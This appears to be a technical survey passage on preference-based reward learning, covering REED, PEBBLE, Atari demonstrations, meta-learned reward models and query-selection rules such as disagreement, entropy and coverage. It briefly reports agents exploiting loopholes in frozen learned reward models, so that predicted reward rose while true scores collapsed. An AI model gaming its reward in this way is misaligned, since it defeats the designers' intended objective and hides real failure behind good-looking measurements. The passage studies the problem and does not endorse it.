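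Metcalf and colleagues tried two losses for the prediction task. Write y for the code of the true next state and ŷ for the prediction, both compressed into a shorter vector. The first loss, called distillation, rewards similarity alone:

$$L^{SS} = -\cos(\hat y, y)$$

Training holds y fixed while it adjusts ŷ. The weakness of this loss is that a network can minimise it by giving every state the same code, since the cosine is then always 1. The second loss, called contrastive, also requires the predictions ŷₖ for other steps in the batch to be unlike y:

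$$L^{C} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(\hat y, y)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\cos(y, \hat y_k)/\tau)}$$

The constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates near matches. If every state had the same code, all the cosines would be equal and the loss would be high.

At each feedback session, the program trains the encoder on all the experience so far, copies its weights into the reward network, and then chooses the queries. The rest of the session runs as in PEBBLE. The smallest budget on the locomotion tasks was 50 labels, collected in ten sessions of five queries. A scripted teacher answered the queries, and each result is an average of ten runs. The scores below compare the agent's return with that of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. They are averaged over all of training, so an agent that learns quickly scores higher.

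| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With distillation | With contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 or 0.83 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 |
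| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 |

For the contrastive loss on Quadruped with 50 labels, the paper reports 0.31 in the main results but 0.83 in the appendix. The main results also list 0.83, with the same standard deviation, for a rival method three columns over, so the paper may have swapped the two entries.

With 50 labels, the gains on locomotion are large. Metcalf and colleagues state that 50 labels with REED do as well as 500 with existing methods. Against PEBBLE, their figures support this on Quadruped but not on Walker (0.66 for REED against 0.74) or Cheetah (0.70 against 0.86). REED saved more labels when the networks worked from camera images. On Walker, 50 labels with the contrastive loss gave a score of 0.28, which is still low but higher than the 0.11 PEBBLE reached with 1,000 labels.

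On the manipulation tasks, distillation collapsed to the same encoding for every input. Successive states of a table-top scene are very similar (average cosine similarity 0.9 across the buffer), so there is little to predict. The contrastive loss avoided the collapse but brought smaller gains, and these tasks still needed thousands of labels.

Two controls support the view that the benefit comes from learning the effects of actions. Without the prediction task, the new network design did no better than PEBBLE's. Training on altered copies of camera images, another task that needs no labels, made almost no difference with 50 labels on Walker. When labels were few, REED's predicted rewards also changed less from session to session, which gives the critic a steadier target.

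Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had less success with earlier attempts to give the reward network a better start. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, they tried using layers from a network trained on photographs, which helped slightly on a few games. Copying weights from the policy destabilised training. A semi-supervised method, which also learns from unlabelled screens, saved few labels and made training less stable. They suggest that rewards in these games may not vary smoothly with what is on the screen, in which case better visual features would not help much.

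### Demonstrations on Atari

Ibarz and colleagues had more success with demonstrations. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each of nine games, and training then began as follows.

1. The policy learns to imitate the expert. The loss pushes the Q-value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin.
2. The policy plays the game, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
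3. In some runs, the program also pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 labels that no one has to give.
4. The reward model trains on the labels, and the policy trains on the demonstrations again, now with learned rewards.
5. The usual loop begins and continues to a total of up to 6,800 requested labels. The demonstrations stay in the replay buffer throughout.

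Demonstrations improve the policy's starting weights and the contents of the buffer. In the runs with automatic labels, they also train the reward network directly. Most runs used a scripted teacher, with three runs per setting.

Demonstrations helped most in games where random play rarely scores. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress. On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They are quick to record if an expert is available. The Montezuma's Revenge recordings amount to about 20 minutes of play, whereas 6,800 labels take about nine hours at the annotators' usual speed. A fifth of the demonstrations, often a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement.

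Comparing results with and without the automatic labels provides the best evidence about the reward network itself, because the policy received the same demonstrations in both cases. The labels raised scores on Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge and made no significant difference on most other games. On Private Eye, learning from preferences without the automatic labels was worse than pure imitation.

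Demonstrations hurt performance where the expert played badly. On Enduro, a racing game, agents outperformed the expert in every setting, and those with demonstrations did worse than those without. On Breakout, the best strategy is to tunnel behind the wall of bricks, which the expert never did. Labels that always favoured the expert therefore lowered the score. Gradually removing the imitation loss helped on Enduro but hurt on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still depended on it.

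Human annotators could also undo the advantage. On Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive.

Even a fully trained reward network was not a safe starting point without further labels. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run on each Atari game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward rose while its score collapsed. The loopholes did not persist when labels kept arriving during training, because the annotator could mark down the new behaviour as soon as it appeared. Metcalf and colleagues had better results in a similar test on locomotion. When REED's reward model had trained on more than 200 labels, new agents on Quadruped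 learned faster from its frozen rewards than from the true ones.

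## Starting from earlier tasks: few-shot preference learning

A reward network trained on unlabelled steps learns what actions do, but not what people want. Earlier tasks can supply some of the missing information. To open a window, a drawer or a door, a robot has to reach a handle and then move it, so comparisons from the window and drawer tasks are useful evidence about the door task.

Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method uses the overlap between tasks. It trains the reward network on comparisons from earlier tasks, so that a few labels are enough to adapt it to a new task. All the tasks must have the same state measurements and controls, though the objects and the reward function can differ. Only the reward network carries over, so the agent still has to learn its policy from the beginning.

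### Learning a starting point

The starting weights come from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine proposed in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). MAML optimises the weights so that they will fit any one task well after a little further training on that task, whereas ordinary training optimises them to fit all the data without that further step.

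It does this in two alternating steps. In the inner step, the program copies the weights ψ for each earlier task i and adjusts the copy on a few of that task's comparisons, Dᵢ:

$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i)$$

In the outer step, it measures the loss of each adjusted copy on other comparisons from the same task, Dᵢ′, and changes the original weights to reduce the total:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i L(\psi_i', D_i')$$

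L is the usual preference loss, and α and β are step sizes. The program takes the outer gradient with respect to ψ, so it has to differentiate through the inner step. It then discards the copies and repeats this with other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh used four tasks at a time and 32 comparisons per task for each step, and let the program learn α as well.

Suppose a reward model has a single weight w, which multiplies the distance a drawer's handle moves towards the robot. The two earlier tasks are opening the drawer and closing it. The starting weight is 0.2, α is 0.5, and in the first pair of clips the handle moves 2 units further towards the robot in one clip than in the other.

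For the opening task, the preference predictor gives the preferred clip a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or 0.60. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.60) × 2 = −0.80, so the inner step raises the weight to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60. The outer step then tests this weight on a second pair, in which the handle movements differ by 1 unit.

| | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.20 | 0.20 |
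| Probability of the preferred clip, first pair | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Weight after the inner step | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Probability of the preferred clip, second pair | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Outer gradient on the starting weight | −0.18 | +0.21 |

The outer gradients add up to about +0.02, so the outer step moves the starting weight slightly towards zero. A single label moves a starting weight of zero to 0.5 or −0.5, so the model rewards the right direction for either task. If the weight started at 2, one label for closing would lower it only to 1.02, and the model would still reward opening.

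A real network has many weights, so it can also store what the tasks have in common, such as the value of reaching the handle. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, a 2019 analysis of MAML, froze some of a network's layers during adaptation and concluded that MAML works mainly because the starting weights already contain useful features. If so, ordinary training on the pooled labels might work nearly as well as MAML. Finn and colleagues found MAML much better than ordinary pre-training in their reinforcement learning tests, but they were adapting policies. Hejna and Sadigh did not compare the two methods for reward networks.

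### The earlier data

Hejna and Sadigh used 10 Meta-World tasks with 25 variations of each, which differ in where the objects and goals are. For each of the 250 variations they ran the benchmark's scripted policies, with some random noise added to the actions, and recorded:

- 15 episodes of the expert policy for that variation
- 25 episodes of policies for other variations of the same task
- 10 episodes of expert policies for unrelated tasks
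- 2 episodes of random actions

The program drew 6,000 pairs of segments at random from each variation's recordings and labelled them using the true reward, for a total of 1.5 million scripted labels. The recordings include near misses, in which the robot handles the right object but moves it to the wrong place, and behaviour unrelated to the task.

This procedure requires a reward function for every earlier task, which preference-based learning is meant to make unnecessary. Hejna and Sadigh suggest two alternatives for when only the old policies are available, though they used neither in their experiments. One is to infer the rewards from the policies' behaviour, and the other is to treat each task's own policy as better at that task than the policies for other tasks.

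### Adapting to the new task

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, as in PEBBLE. On Meta-World with a scripted teacher, a feedback session takes place every 5,000 steps.

1. The teacher answers 8 to 20 queries, and the program adds the labels to those from earlier sessions.
2. The program returns the reward networks to their meta-learned weights, discarding all previous adaptation.
3. It takes up to 40 inner steps on all the labels so far, stopping once the networks reproduce 95% of them. If 40 steps are not enough, it continues with Adam, a standard optimiser.
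4. The agent trains by soft actor-critic on the new rewards until the next session.

### Results with a scripted teacher

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six Meta-World tasks that the network had not seen, with five runs each. They set the label budgets at one twentieth of PEBBLE's largest: 200 for Window Close and Door Close, 500 for Door Unlock and Button Press, 1,000 for Drawer Open and 2,500 for Sweep Into. The agent reached a success rate near 100% on almost all the tasks. On every task except Button Press, it eventually matched soft actor-critic trained with the true reward.

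PEBBLE learned nothing useful on these budgets. With 20 times as many labels, it only matched the few-shot method. On three tasks, the few-shot method did almost as well when Hejna and Sadigh halved its budget. They ran PEBBLE without its exploration stage, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. A more serious qualification is that the few-shot method also had labels from earlier tasks, while PEBBLE had none.

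The method also worked on a locomotion task, Cheetah Velocity, in which the robot must run at 1.5 metres per second. The earlier tasks used ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 metres per second, with 40,000 scripted comparisons each. Learning converged after about 100 labels, however they were spread over training, while PEBBLE was still far behind after 1,000. This transfer is easy because the new speed lies in the middle of the old ones and nothing else changes.

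For a physical test, Hejna and Sadigh trained policies in simulation and ran them on a Franka Panda robot arm, which had to move its hand or push a block to an unseen position. The earlier data covered 75 goals for reaching and 16 for pushing. The new tasks used 200 labels for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. The figures below are average final distances from the goal, in centimetres, with standard deviations.

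| Task | Few-shot | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 ± 4.1 | 10.5 ± 5.6 |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.9 ± 6.7 |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 ± 17.5 | 28.0 ± 6.5 |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 ± 3.5 | 17.3 ± 9.7 |

The few-shot policies came closer every time, but none of their averages met the paper's standard for success of 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. Some of the error comes from moving the policies out of simulation. For example, the cameras probably located the block less accurately on one side of the table.

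### Why returning to the starting weights helps

A baseline called "Init" starts from the same meta-learned weights but, like PEBBLE, continues training from its current weights at each session instead of returning to the meta-learned ones. On Meta-World, Init generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. On Cheetah Velocity, it was nearly as good as the full method.

One likely reason is that MAML trains one particular set of starting weights to adapt in a few gradient steps. After several sessions of continued training, the weights have moved away from that starting point and may no longer adapt quickly. Returning to the starting weights also avoids the bias towards early labels, because every label gets the same number of passes. Unlike a reset to random weights, it keeps what the network learned from earlier tasks.

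However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the return, because Init also trains with Adam throughout, while the full method mainly uses inner steps whose sizes MAML has learned. Part of the difference may therefore come from the optimiser.

Staying close to the starting weights may be useful in itself. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) adapted working reward models to a new style, such as closing a drawer from the right. When all the weights were retrained on 200 labels, rewards were high in only a small region of states. A robot following such a reward may push on the table from the right and leave the drawer open.

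Their remedy freezes each original weight matrix and learns a small correction to it:

$$h = \psi_0 x + \psi_B \psi_A x$$

Here x is the layer's input, h is its output, and ψ_B and ψ_A are narrow matrices. The experiments used a rank of 16, so the correction to a 256 × 256 layer has 8,192 weights instead of 65,536. On Button Press with 200 labels, the agent's return on the original task was 1,044 with the correction and 210 with full retraining, averaged over five runs. A four-legged robot that had to follow a person on one side succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts with the correction, compared with 10% with full retraining. The restriction can also make the new style harder to learn. With 200 labels on Drawer Close, full retraining scored better on style but worse on closing the drawer.

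### When earlier tasks mislead

The same restraint is a disadvantage if the earlier tasks favour behaviour that doesn't suit the new one. In a trial with a human teacher, PEBBLE failed completely on Window Close but made some progress on Door Close. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it. The meta-learned reward instead encouraged the robot to take hold of the handle first, as the earlier tasks had required. They think pre-training constrained the reward model too much here. They expect starting from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones, but they did not test how different the task would have to be.

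Too little earlier data is also a problem. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, retrained the few-shot method on three or fewer earlier tasks, with 100 labels from each, and gave it 100 human labels on the new task. It did poorly throughout. The original method used far more than the roughly ten thousand earlier labels that Wang and colleagues attribute to it, so their test reduced its data even more drastically than they suggest. The test is still realistic for anyone who has to collect the earlier labels from people.

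### Choosing among policies the agent already has

A new task needs even fewer labels if the agent has already learned how to do it and only has to identify which task the teacher has in mind. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a method called ANOLE. ANOLE first trains one policy on many tasks, using each task's true reward. The policy takes an extra input z, a short list of numbers that represents the task. A second network learns to predict which of two trajectories is better for any given z.

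On a new task, the program draws a pool of candidate values of z. It keeps count of how many of the teacher's answers each candidate has predicted wrongly, and after ten answers it gives the policy the candidate with the fewest mistakes. No weights change. If the teacher never errs, a good query eliminates about half of the candidates, so ten answers could single out one among roughly a thousand.

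Eliminating a candidate after one mismatch is dangerous when the teacher sometimes errs. Ren and colleagues therefore use a measure from information theory, Berlekamp's volume, which counts the ways in which a candidate could still turn out to be right. If n queries remain and the teacher can make at most m more mistakes under that candidate, its volume is

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{m} \binom{n}{\ell}$$

Suppose the method allows for two wrong answers in ten and six queries remain. A candidate with no mismatches has a volume of 1 + 6 + 15 = 22, a candidate with one mismatch has 7, and a candidate with two has 1. A third mismatch eliminates a candidate. The program looks for the query whose less helpful answer leaves the smallest total volume.

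On six simulated locomotion benchmarks with 20% of the answers wrong, this method worked better than choosing queries at random or by plain binary search. When no answers were wrong, binary search did equally well. A human participant who saw the goal direction drawn on the screen got 6.2% of the answers wrong, and the agent did better than it did with the noisier scripted teacher.

Ten labels are enough for ANOLE because the benchmark tasks differ mainly in direction, speed or target location. ANOLE can only select behaviour within the range its policy has learned, and it assumes that the robot and its surroundings respond to actions as they did in the earlier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh's agent needs more labels, but it can learn to handle an object that no earlier policy has handled.

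### Reward models that carry over to new tasks and robots

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses MAML to adapt reward models for language models to individual users, and *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) uses it to adapt them to new languages. In robotics, newer methods often start from a vision-language model already trained on large numbers of images and their descriptions.

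Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, use a vision-language model to label pairs of clips by how well the images match a description of the task. Without human labels, the model's answers were too noisy to train a successful agent. They therefore added two small trainable layers, adapted these with human labels, and asked for human answers only on doubtful pairs. On a new task, the method matched PEBBLE while using half as many human labels. When they reused the layers from a related task (closing a door before closing a drawer, or closing a window before opening it), it needed 500 labels to match PEBBLE with 2,000, not counting the labels for the first task.

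Wang and colleagues' method, PrefO2O, needs no labels on the new task. It represents each labelled pair from the earlier tasks by the difference between its two clips. It then matches new pairs to old ones that have a similar position relative to the other pairs, copies their labels, and gives less weight to doubtful matches. With 100 human labels on each of up to three earlier tasks, agents matched or outperformed PEBBLE-style agents that had scripted labels on the new task. Moving to a different simulated robot lowered performance by 5 to 15 percentage points. Results with a single earlier task depended heavily on which task it was, so the method still needs tasks that resemble each other.

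*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) also reuses old labels. It trains a model to recognise preferences in earlier tasks, then uses the model to label demonstrations of a new task. In simulation, these labels were 96.4% accurate. The method needs a list of possible preferences in advance, and the new demonstrations must already contain them.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the few earlier tasks with more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Its reward model takes a video and a written instruction and estimates how far the task has progressed. It also learns to pick the better of two videos. These comparisons need no new human labels, because a program pairs successes with failures, videos of the instructed task with videos of other tasks, and normal videos with partly reversed ones.

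The researchers measured how well the rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, with 1 being a perfect score. In scenes outside the training data, a model trained only to predict progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons to the training raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts as well raised it to 0.64. A smaller network without the vision-language model scored 0.01.

In the same study, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested whether the starting weights matter by fine-tuning Robometer and the vision-language model underneath it in the same way on 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections. Robometer scored 0.44 before fine-tuning and 0.80 after, while the plain model scored 0.10 after fine-tuning. On a physical arm, Robometer's rewards raised the success rate of an already trained policy from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, with no preference labels for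 the task.

The reward model in *Grana* (2026) also takes written instructions, so all of it can move to a new task without changes to its inputs or outputs. After learning to score one robot's assembly of a model aeroplane, it needed only 10 labelled recordings to adapt to another robot. Its typical error was then 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 9. However, those labels score progress, so they don't show which of two successful ways of assembling the aeroplane a person would prefer.

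## Choosing pairs by disagreement, entropy or coverage

After 200,000 steps of training in 1,000-step episodes, a replay buffer contains about 190,000 overlapping 50-step segments, or about 18 billion possible pairs. Teachers may answer only a few hundred queries, so even a well-initialised reward model depends on which pairs the program shows them.

The ideal query is the one whose answer would improve the agent most. Lee and colleagues explain in the PEBBLE paper that finding it is intractable, because the program would have to work out how the agent would behave after retraining on each possible answer. Practical rules use scores that are easier to compute. Some measure how uncertain the reward model is about a pair, and others measure how much the pairs in a batch differ from one another.

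### From a candidate pool to a batch of queries

Most systems choose queries in the same way at each feedback session:

1. The program draws segments at random from the replay buffer and pairs them up to form a candidate pool.
2. It gives every pair in the pool a score.
3. It shows the teacher the pairs with the highest scores and discards the rest.

In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) show the teacher 10% of the pairs in each pool. With their smallest Meta-World budget, 400 labels at 10 queries per session, the program scores 100 pairs per session and discards 90. Hejna and Sadigh use the same ratio, as Christiano and colleagues did.

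Scoring the candidate pairs takes little compute. With three reward networks and 50-step segments, a pool of 100 pairs needs 30,000 reward predictions, while soft actor-critic processes about 2.5 million stored steps to train the policy between two feedback sessions. Training three reward networks instead of one adds more compute than the scoring does.

The size of the pool determines how selective the program is. If the pool is no larger than the batch, the teacher sees every pair and the scores make no difference. A very large pool lets the program find more extreme pairs, including very unusual ones. The scores are of little use in the first session, because the networks have not yet been trained on any labels for the task. Hejna and Sadigh therefore choose the first session's queries at random.

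### Five kinds of rule

Let $P_i$ be the probability, under reward network i, that the teacher prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ⁰. Let $\bar P$ be the average of $P_i$ over the N networks and M the number of queries in the session.

Uniform selection draws M pairs at random and needs no scores. It is the natural control for every other rule.

Disagreement selection picks the pairs on which the networks' predictions vary most:

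$$\text{disagreement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(P_i - \bar P\right)^2}$$

Some papers use the variance, which is the square of this number and ranks the pairs in the same order.

Entropy selection picks the pairs for which the predicted answer is closest to a coin toss:

$$H(P) = -P\log P - (1-P)\log(1-P)$$

The entropy is highest, at log 2 or about 0.69, when P is 0.5, and it falls to zero as P approaches 0 or 1. The rule therefore selects pairs of segments with nearly equal predicted rewards. It works with a single network or with the average prediction of an ensemble.

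Coverage selection ignores the reward model and spreads the queries over the pool. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues join the states of both segments into one long list of numbers, x. For Cheetah, with 17 measurements and 50-step segments, x has 1,700 entries. From the pool G, the program looks for a set C of M pairs, called centres, that leaves no pair far from its nearest centre:

$$\min_{C \subset G,\;|C| = M}\;\max_{x \in G}\;\min_{c \in C}\lVert x - c\rVert$$

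Finding the best set would take too long, so the program builds one greedily by repeatedly adding the pair whose nearest centre is furthest away. Suppose five pairs lie along a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the program starts with the pair at 0. It next adds the pair at 10, which leaves every pair within 2 of a centre. If it can make a third query, it adds the pair at 2, which is now the furthest from any centre.

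Hybrid selection first uses disagreement or entropy to reduce the pool of pairs to an intermediate size, then uses coverage to choose from those that remain.

### What a label can and cannot settle

Disagreement and entropy both measure uncertainty, but they can rank the same pairs differently. Suppose an ensemble of three networks makes these predictions:

| Pair | Three predictions | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Disagreement |
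|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 |

Entropy gives A and B the same score, while disagreement picks B. If the entropy rule used only the first network, it would give B and C the same score.

The networks all predict that the two segments in A are about equally good. If they are right, the pair is a near-tie, and further labels will not make the answer more predictable. In B, the first and third networks assign high probability to opposite answers. They can't both be right, so a label will correct at least one of them. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data can remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain however much data were collected. Mutual information, a measure computed from entropies, makes the same distinction.

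The two pairs affect training differently because the effect depends on the gap between the prediction and the label. If the teacher calls each pair a tie, the gap for A is zero in all three networks, so none of them changes. The gaps for B are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so training moves the two confident networks towards each other. If the teacher has to choose a winner in A, each answer moves all three networks by the same amount, but the next answer to a similar pair may well move them back.

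Disagreement is still an imperfect measure of what the networks have yet to learn. They may all predict 0.5 for A only because no label so far has given them information about the behaviour it shows. They may also all be wrong about C. If the teacher prefers the segment they rated at 0.1, every network's prediction is off by 0.9, so this label would be the most useful of all. Neither disagreement nor entropy would choose C ahead of B, but uniform selection sometimes would, which is a good reason to keep some random queries in every batch.

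### Tests against uniform selection

Several groups have compared these rules with uniform selection while keeping the rest of the method the same.

| Study | Tasks | Labels per run | Runs | Result compared with uniform selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 | 5 | Disagreement did worse on some tasks |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari | 5,500 | 3 | No consistent gain from disagreement |
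| Ibarz and colleagues | Atari | Not stated | Not stated | No improvement from disagreement |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Quadruped | 1,400 | 10 | Disagreement and entropy did better |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Walker, Cheetah | 1,400 | 10 | No extra gain |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Drawer Close, Window Open | Varied by task | 10 | Little difference |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Four other Meta-World tasks | Varied by task | 10 | Disagreement and entropy generally did better |
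| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | Quadruped | 1,000 or 2,000 | 10 | Disagreement and entropy did better, coverage did not |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Drawer Open | 1,000 | 5 | Disagreement did better |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Several other Meta-World tasks | 200 to 2,500 | 5 | No large difference |

The early results were discouraging. Christiano and colleagues call their rule "a crude approximation". Ibarz and colleagues, who built on that system, found that the ensemble slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it and chose clips at random. This is weak evidence because they report it in one sentence without figures, but they also write that selecting by uncertainty would be ideal, so they had no obvious reason to abandon it lightly.

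The best evidence for choosing queries by disagreement or entropy comes from Quadruped, where Lee and colleagues found a benefit in both of their papers. B-Pref tested six rules: uniform, disagreement, entropy, coverage, and two hybrids that added coverage to disagreement or entropy. Disagreement and entropy alone did better than the other four, and coverage also slowed query selection. All of this evidence comes from one robot, so it doesn't rule out coverage elsewhere.

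B-Pref also includes a test with a scripted teacher that declares a tie when the total rewards of two segments differ by less than 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a segment. For an agent with a return of 500 in a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step segment earns 25 on average, so the threshold is 2.5. With 2,000 queries on Quadruped, disagreement and entropy drew more ties than the other rules, but their agents still earned higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain queries give the reward model more information. The three-pair example shows how even a tie could be informative, because calling B equal corrects two of the three networks.

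The results for entropy may still be too favourable, because a standard scripted teacher answers even a near-tie correctly, while a person may guess. Hejna and Sadigh found that pairs with high disagreement often looked identical to people. The test with ties covers people who say that two clips look the same, but not people who guess.

More recent studies also report moderate benefits. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses each batch of labels to narrow the set of candidate reward functions. Varying its disagreement threshold on Walker showed that disagreement-based queries can speed up learning, whereas PEBBLE gained nothing from them on the same robot. The two methods learn their rewards differently, so the results don't contradict each other. In *LEMUR*, choosing queries by entropy from a pool ten times the batch size brought only a modest gain over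 uniform selection.

Comparisons between whole methods often don't measure the effect of pair selection. Park and colleagues, for example, use disagreement to choose pairs for both SURF and PEBBLE, so the difference between the two methods' results must come from something else.

### Why the gains vary

With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE already matches training on the true reward on Walker and Cheetah, so a better rule for choosing pairs cannot raise the final return much on these easy tasks. Almost any two Cheetah clips also differ in speed, so even a random pair is informative. On Drawer Open, the arm may never touch the handle in either clip of a random pair, so a rule that finds the few informative pairs can help much more. The lack of a gain on Walker and Cheetah with 1,400 labels therefore doesn't rule out a gain with 100.

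Ensembles of three networks, which most of these studies used, are also too small to measure disagreement reliably. Suppose half of all the networks that fit the labels would favour one segment of a pair and half the other. Three networks drawn at random would all favour the same segment a quarter of the time, so the program could miss a pair that deserves a label. With ten networks, this would happen about one time in 500. Chance can also make three networks disagree unusually strongly, and choosing the pairs with the highest disagreement scores favours these cases. Lee and colleagues suggest that Bayesian methods might give better estimates.

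Another problem is that the program scores each pair separately and chooses the whole batch before it sees any answers. If pair B has nine near-copies in the pool, all ten have high scores and may fill a session of ten queries. The first answer would have settled most of the disagreement, so the other nine labels add little. Uniform selection rarely has this problem, because random pairs from a varied buffer tend to differ.

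Coverage should help with near-copies, but it did poorly on Quadruped, possibly because distance between raw states is a poor guide to whether two clips show the same behaviour. Two clips of the same trot that start half a stride apart can have very different states, because the legs are in different positions at every timestep. Swapping the order of the two clips in a pair also changes the distance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but expect it to matter little, since the program is unlikely to draw the same two clips in both orders.

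Smaller batches are another remedy, because they let the program retrain the networks and rescore the candidates more often. But the teacher then has to return more often, and the benefit may be small. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 gave similar results on Walker with 20% of the labels wrong.

Querying outliers can also waste labels. Reward networks tend to disagree most about behaviour unlike anything in the labelled clips, such as a robot flailing on its back after a fall. A label would reduce the disagreement but may not be relevant to the current policy, since the agent may never behave that way again. Hejna and Sadigh cite research on active learning (choosing which data to label) to argue that such methods are not much more efficient than random sampling in practice. One of the papers they cite examines how outliers cause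 harm when a model learns to answer questions about images.

Ranking pairs by uncertainty helps only if some pairs are clearly more uncertain than others. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to correct a learned model of the environment, found that active selection offered little advantage when the model was trained from scratch. The paper suggests that such a model is about equally uncertain everywhere. A model that already has some training is uncertain mainly where its earlier data was sparse, so the selection rule can target those areas. This explanation is tentative and comes from a related problem, but it would also apply to a new reward network. With a small label budget, much of the labelling may be done before the uncertainty scores become informative.

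### Checking whether a rule earns its cost

The simplest check is to replace the rule with uniform selection and keep everything else the same, including the timetable, segment length and exploration stage. Both versions should also use the same ensemble, because averaging several networks can improve the rewards even when the program chooses queries at random.

The comparison needs several label budgets, including some at which uniform selection clearly falls short of training on the true reward. With a large budget, both versions may reach the maximum return even if one needs fewer labels to get there. A plot of return against the number of labels shows how many more labels uniform selection needs to reach the same performance.

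Reinforcement learning results vary so much between runs that three or five runs can easily give the wrong answer. B-Pref is a good model for the statistics. Lee and colleagues ran each setting ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs. They calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, resampling whole runs to see how much the mean changes. If the interval for the difference between two rules for choosing pairs includes zero, the test has not shown a benefit.

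A rule that needs fewer labels should also save the teacher a worthwhile amount of time. Suppose uniform selection needs 1,000 labels and disagreement needs 800. At four seconds per answer, disagreement saves about 13 minutes. But if its pairs are harder to judge and take five seconds each, both rules take 4,000 seconds. Any time the teacher spends waiting for the program to choose queries also reduces the saving.

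A person cannot label ten full training runs for each rule, so a smaller test evaluates only the reward model. With the replay buffer fixed, the program collects 100 labels using the rule being tested and 100 using uniform selection. It trains a separate ensemble on each set, then measures how well both predict the teacher's answers to another 100 pairs. These test pairs should be selected uniformly, because pairs chosen for their uncertainty are difficult by design and would make any model look inaccurate.

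With 100 test pairs and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, so this test can detect only a large difference. It also measures prediction accuracy, not the agent's behaviour. A clear failure on the test is still a good reason to choose queries at random.

LEMUR uses uniform selection by default. In its test, this recovered most of the achievable return without a candidate pool or any estimate of uncertainty. How much behaviour each query covered mattered much more than which segments the program chose. But longer clips take longer to watch, so a fair comparison of clip lengths should count the teacher's viewing time as well as the number of queries.

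## Choosing pairs by expected information

An ensemble of three reward networks gives only three estimates of what the teacher wants. A Bayesian method assigns a probability to every reward function under consideration and updates these probabilities after each label. For each candidate query, the program can calculate how much each possible answer would narrow the distribution. It then chooses the query expected to narrow it most.

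### Volume removal for linear rewards

The calculation is simplest when the reward depends on a few measurable features. For a self-driving car, these might be its speed and its distance from other cars. Let φ(σ) be the list of feature totals for a segment σ, and let w hold one weight per feature, so that the segment's total reward is w·φ(σ). The program knows the features, so it only has to learn w. For a pair of segments, let x be the difference φ(σ¹) − φ(σ⁰). The preference predictor becomes

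$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0 \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

After a label y, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each w by the probability that this w gave to the answer:

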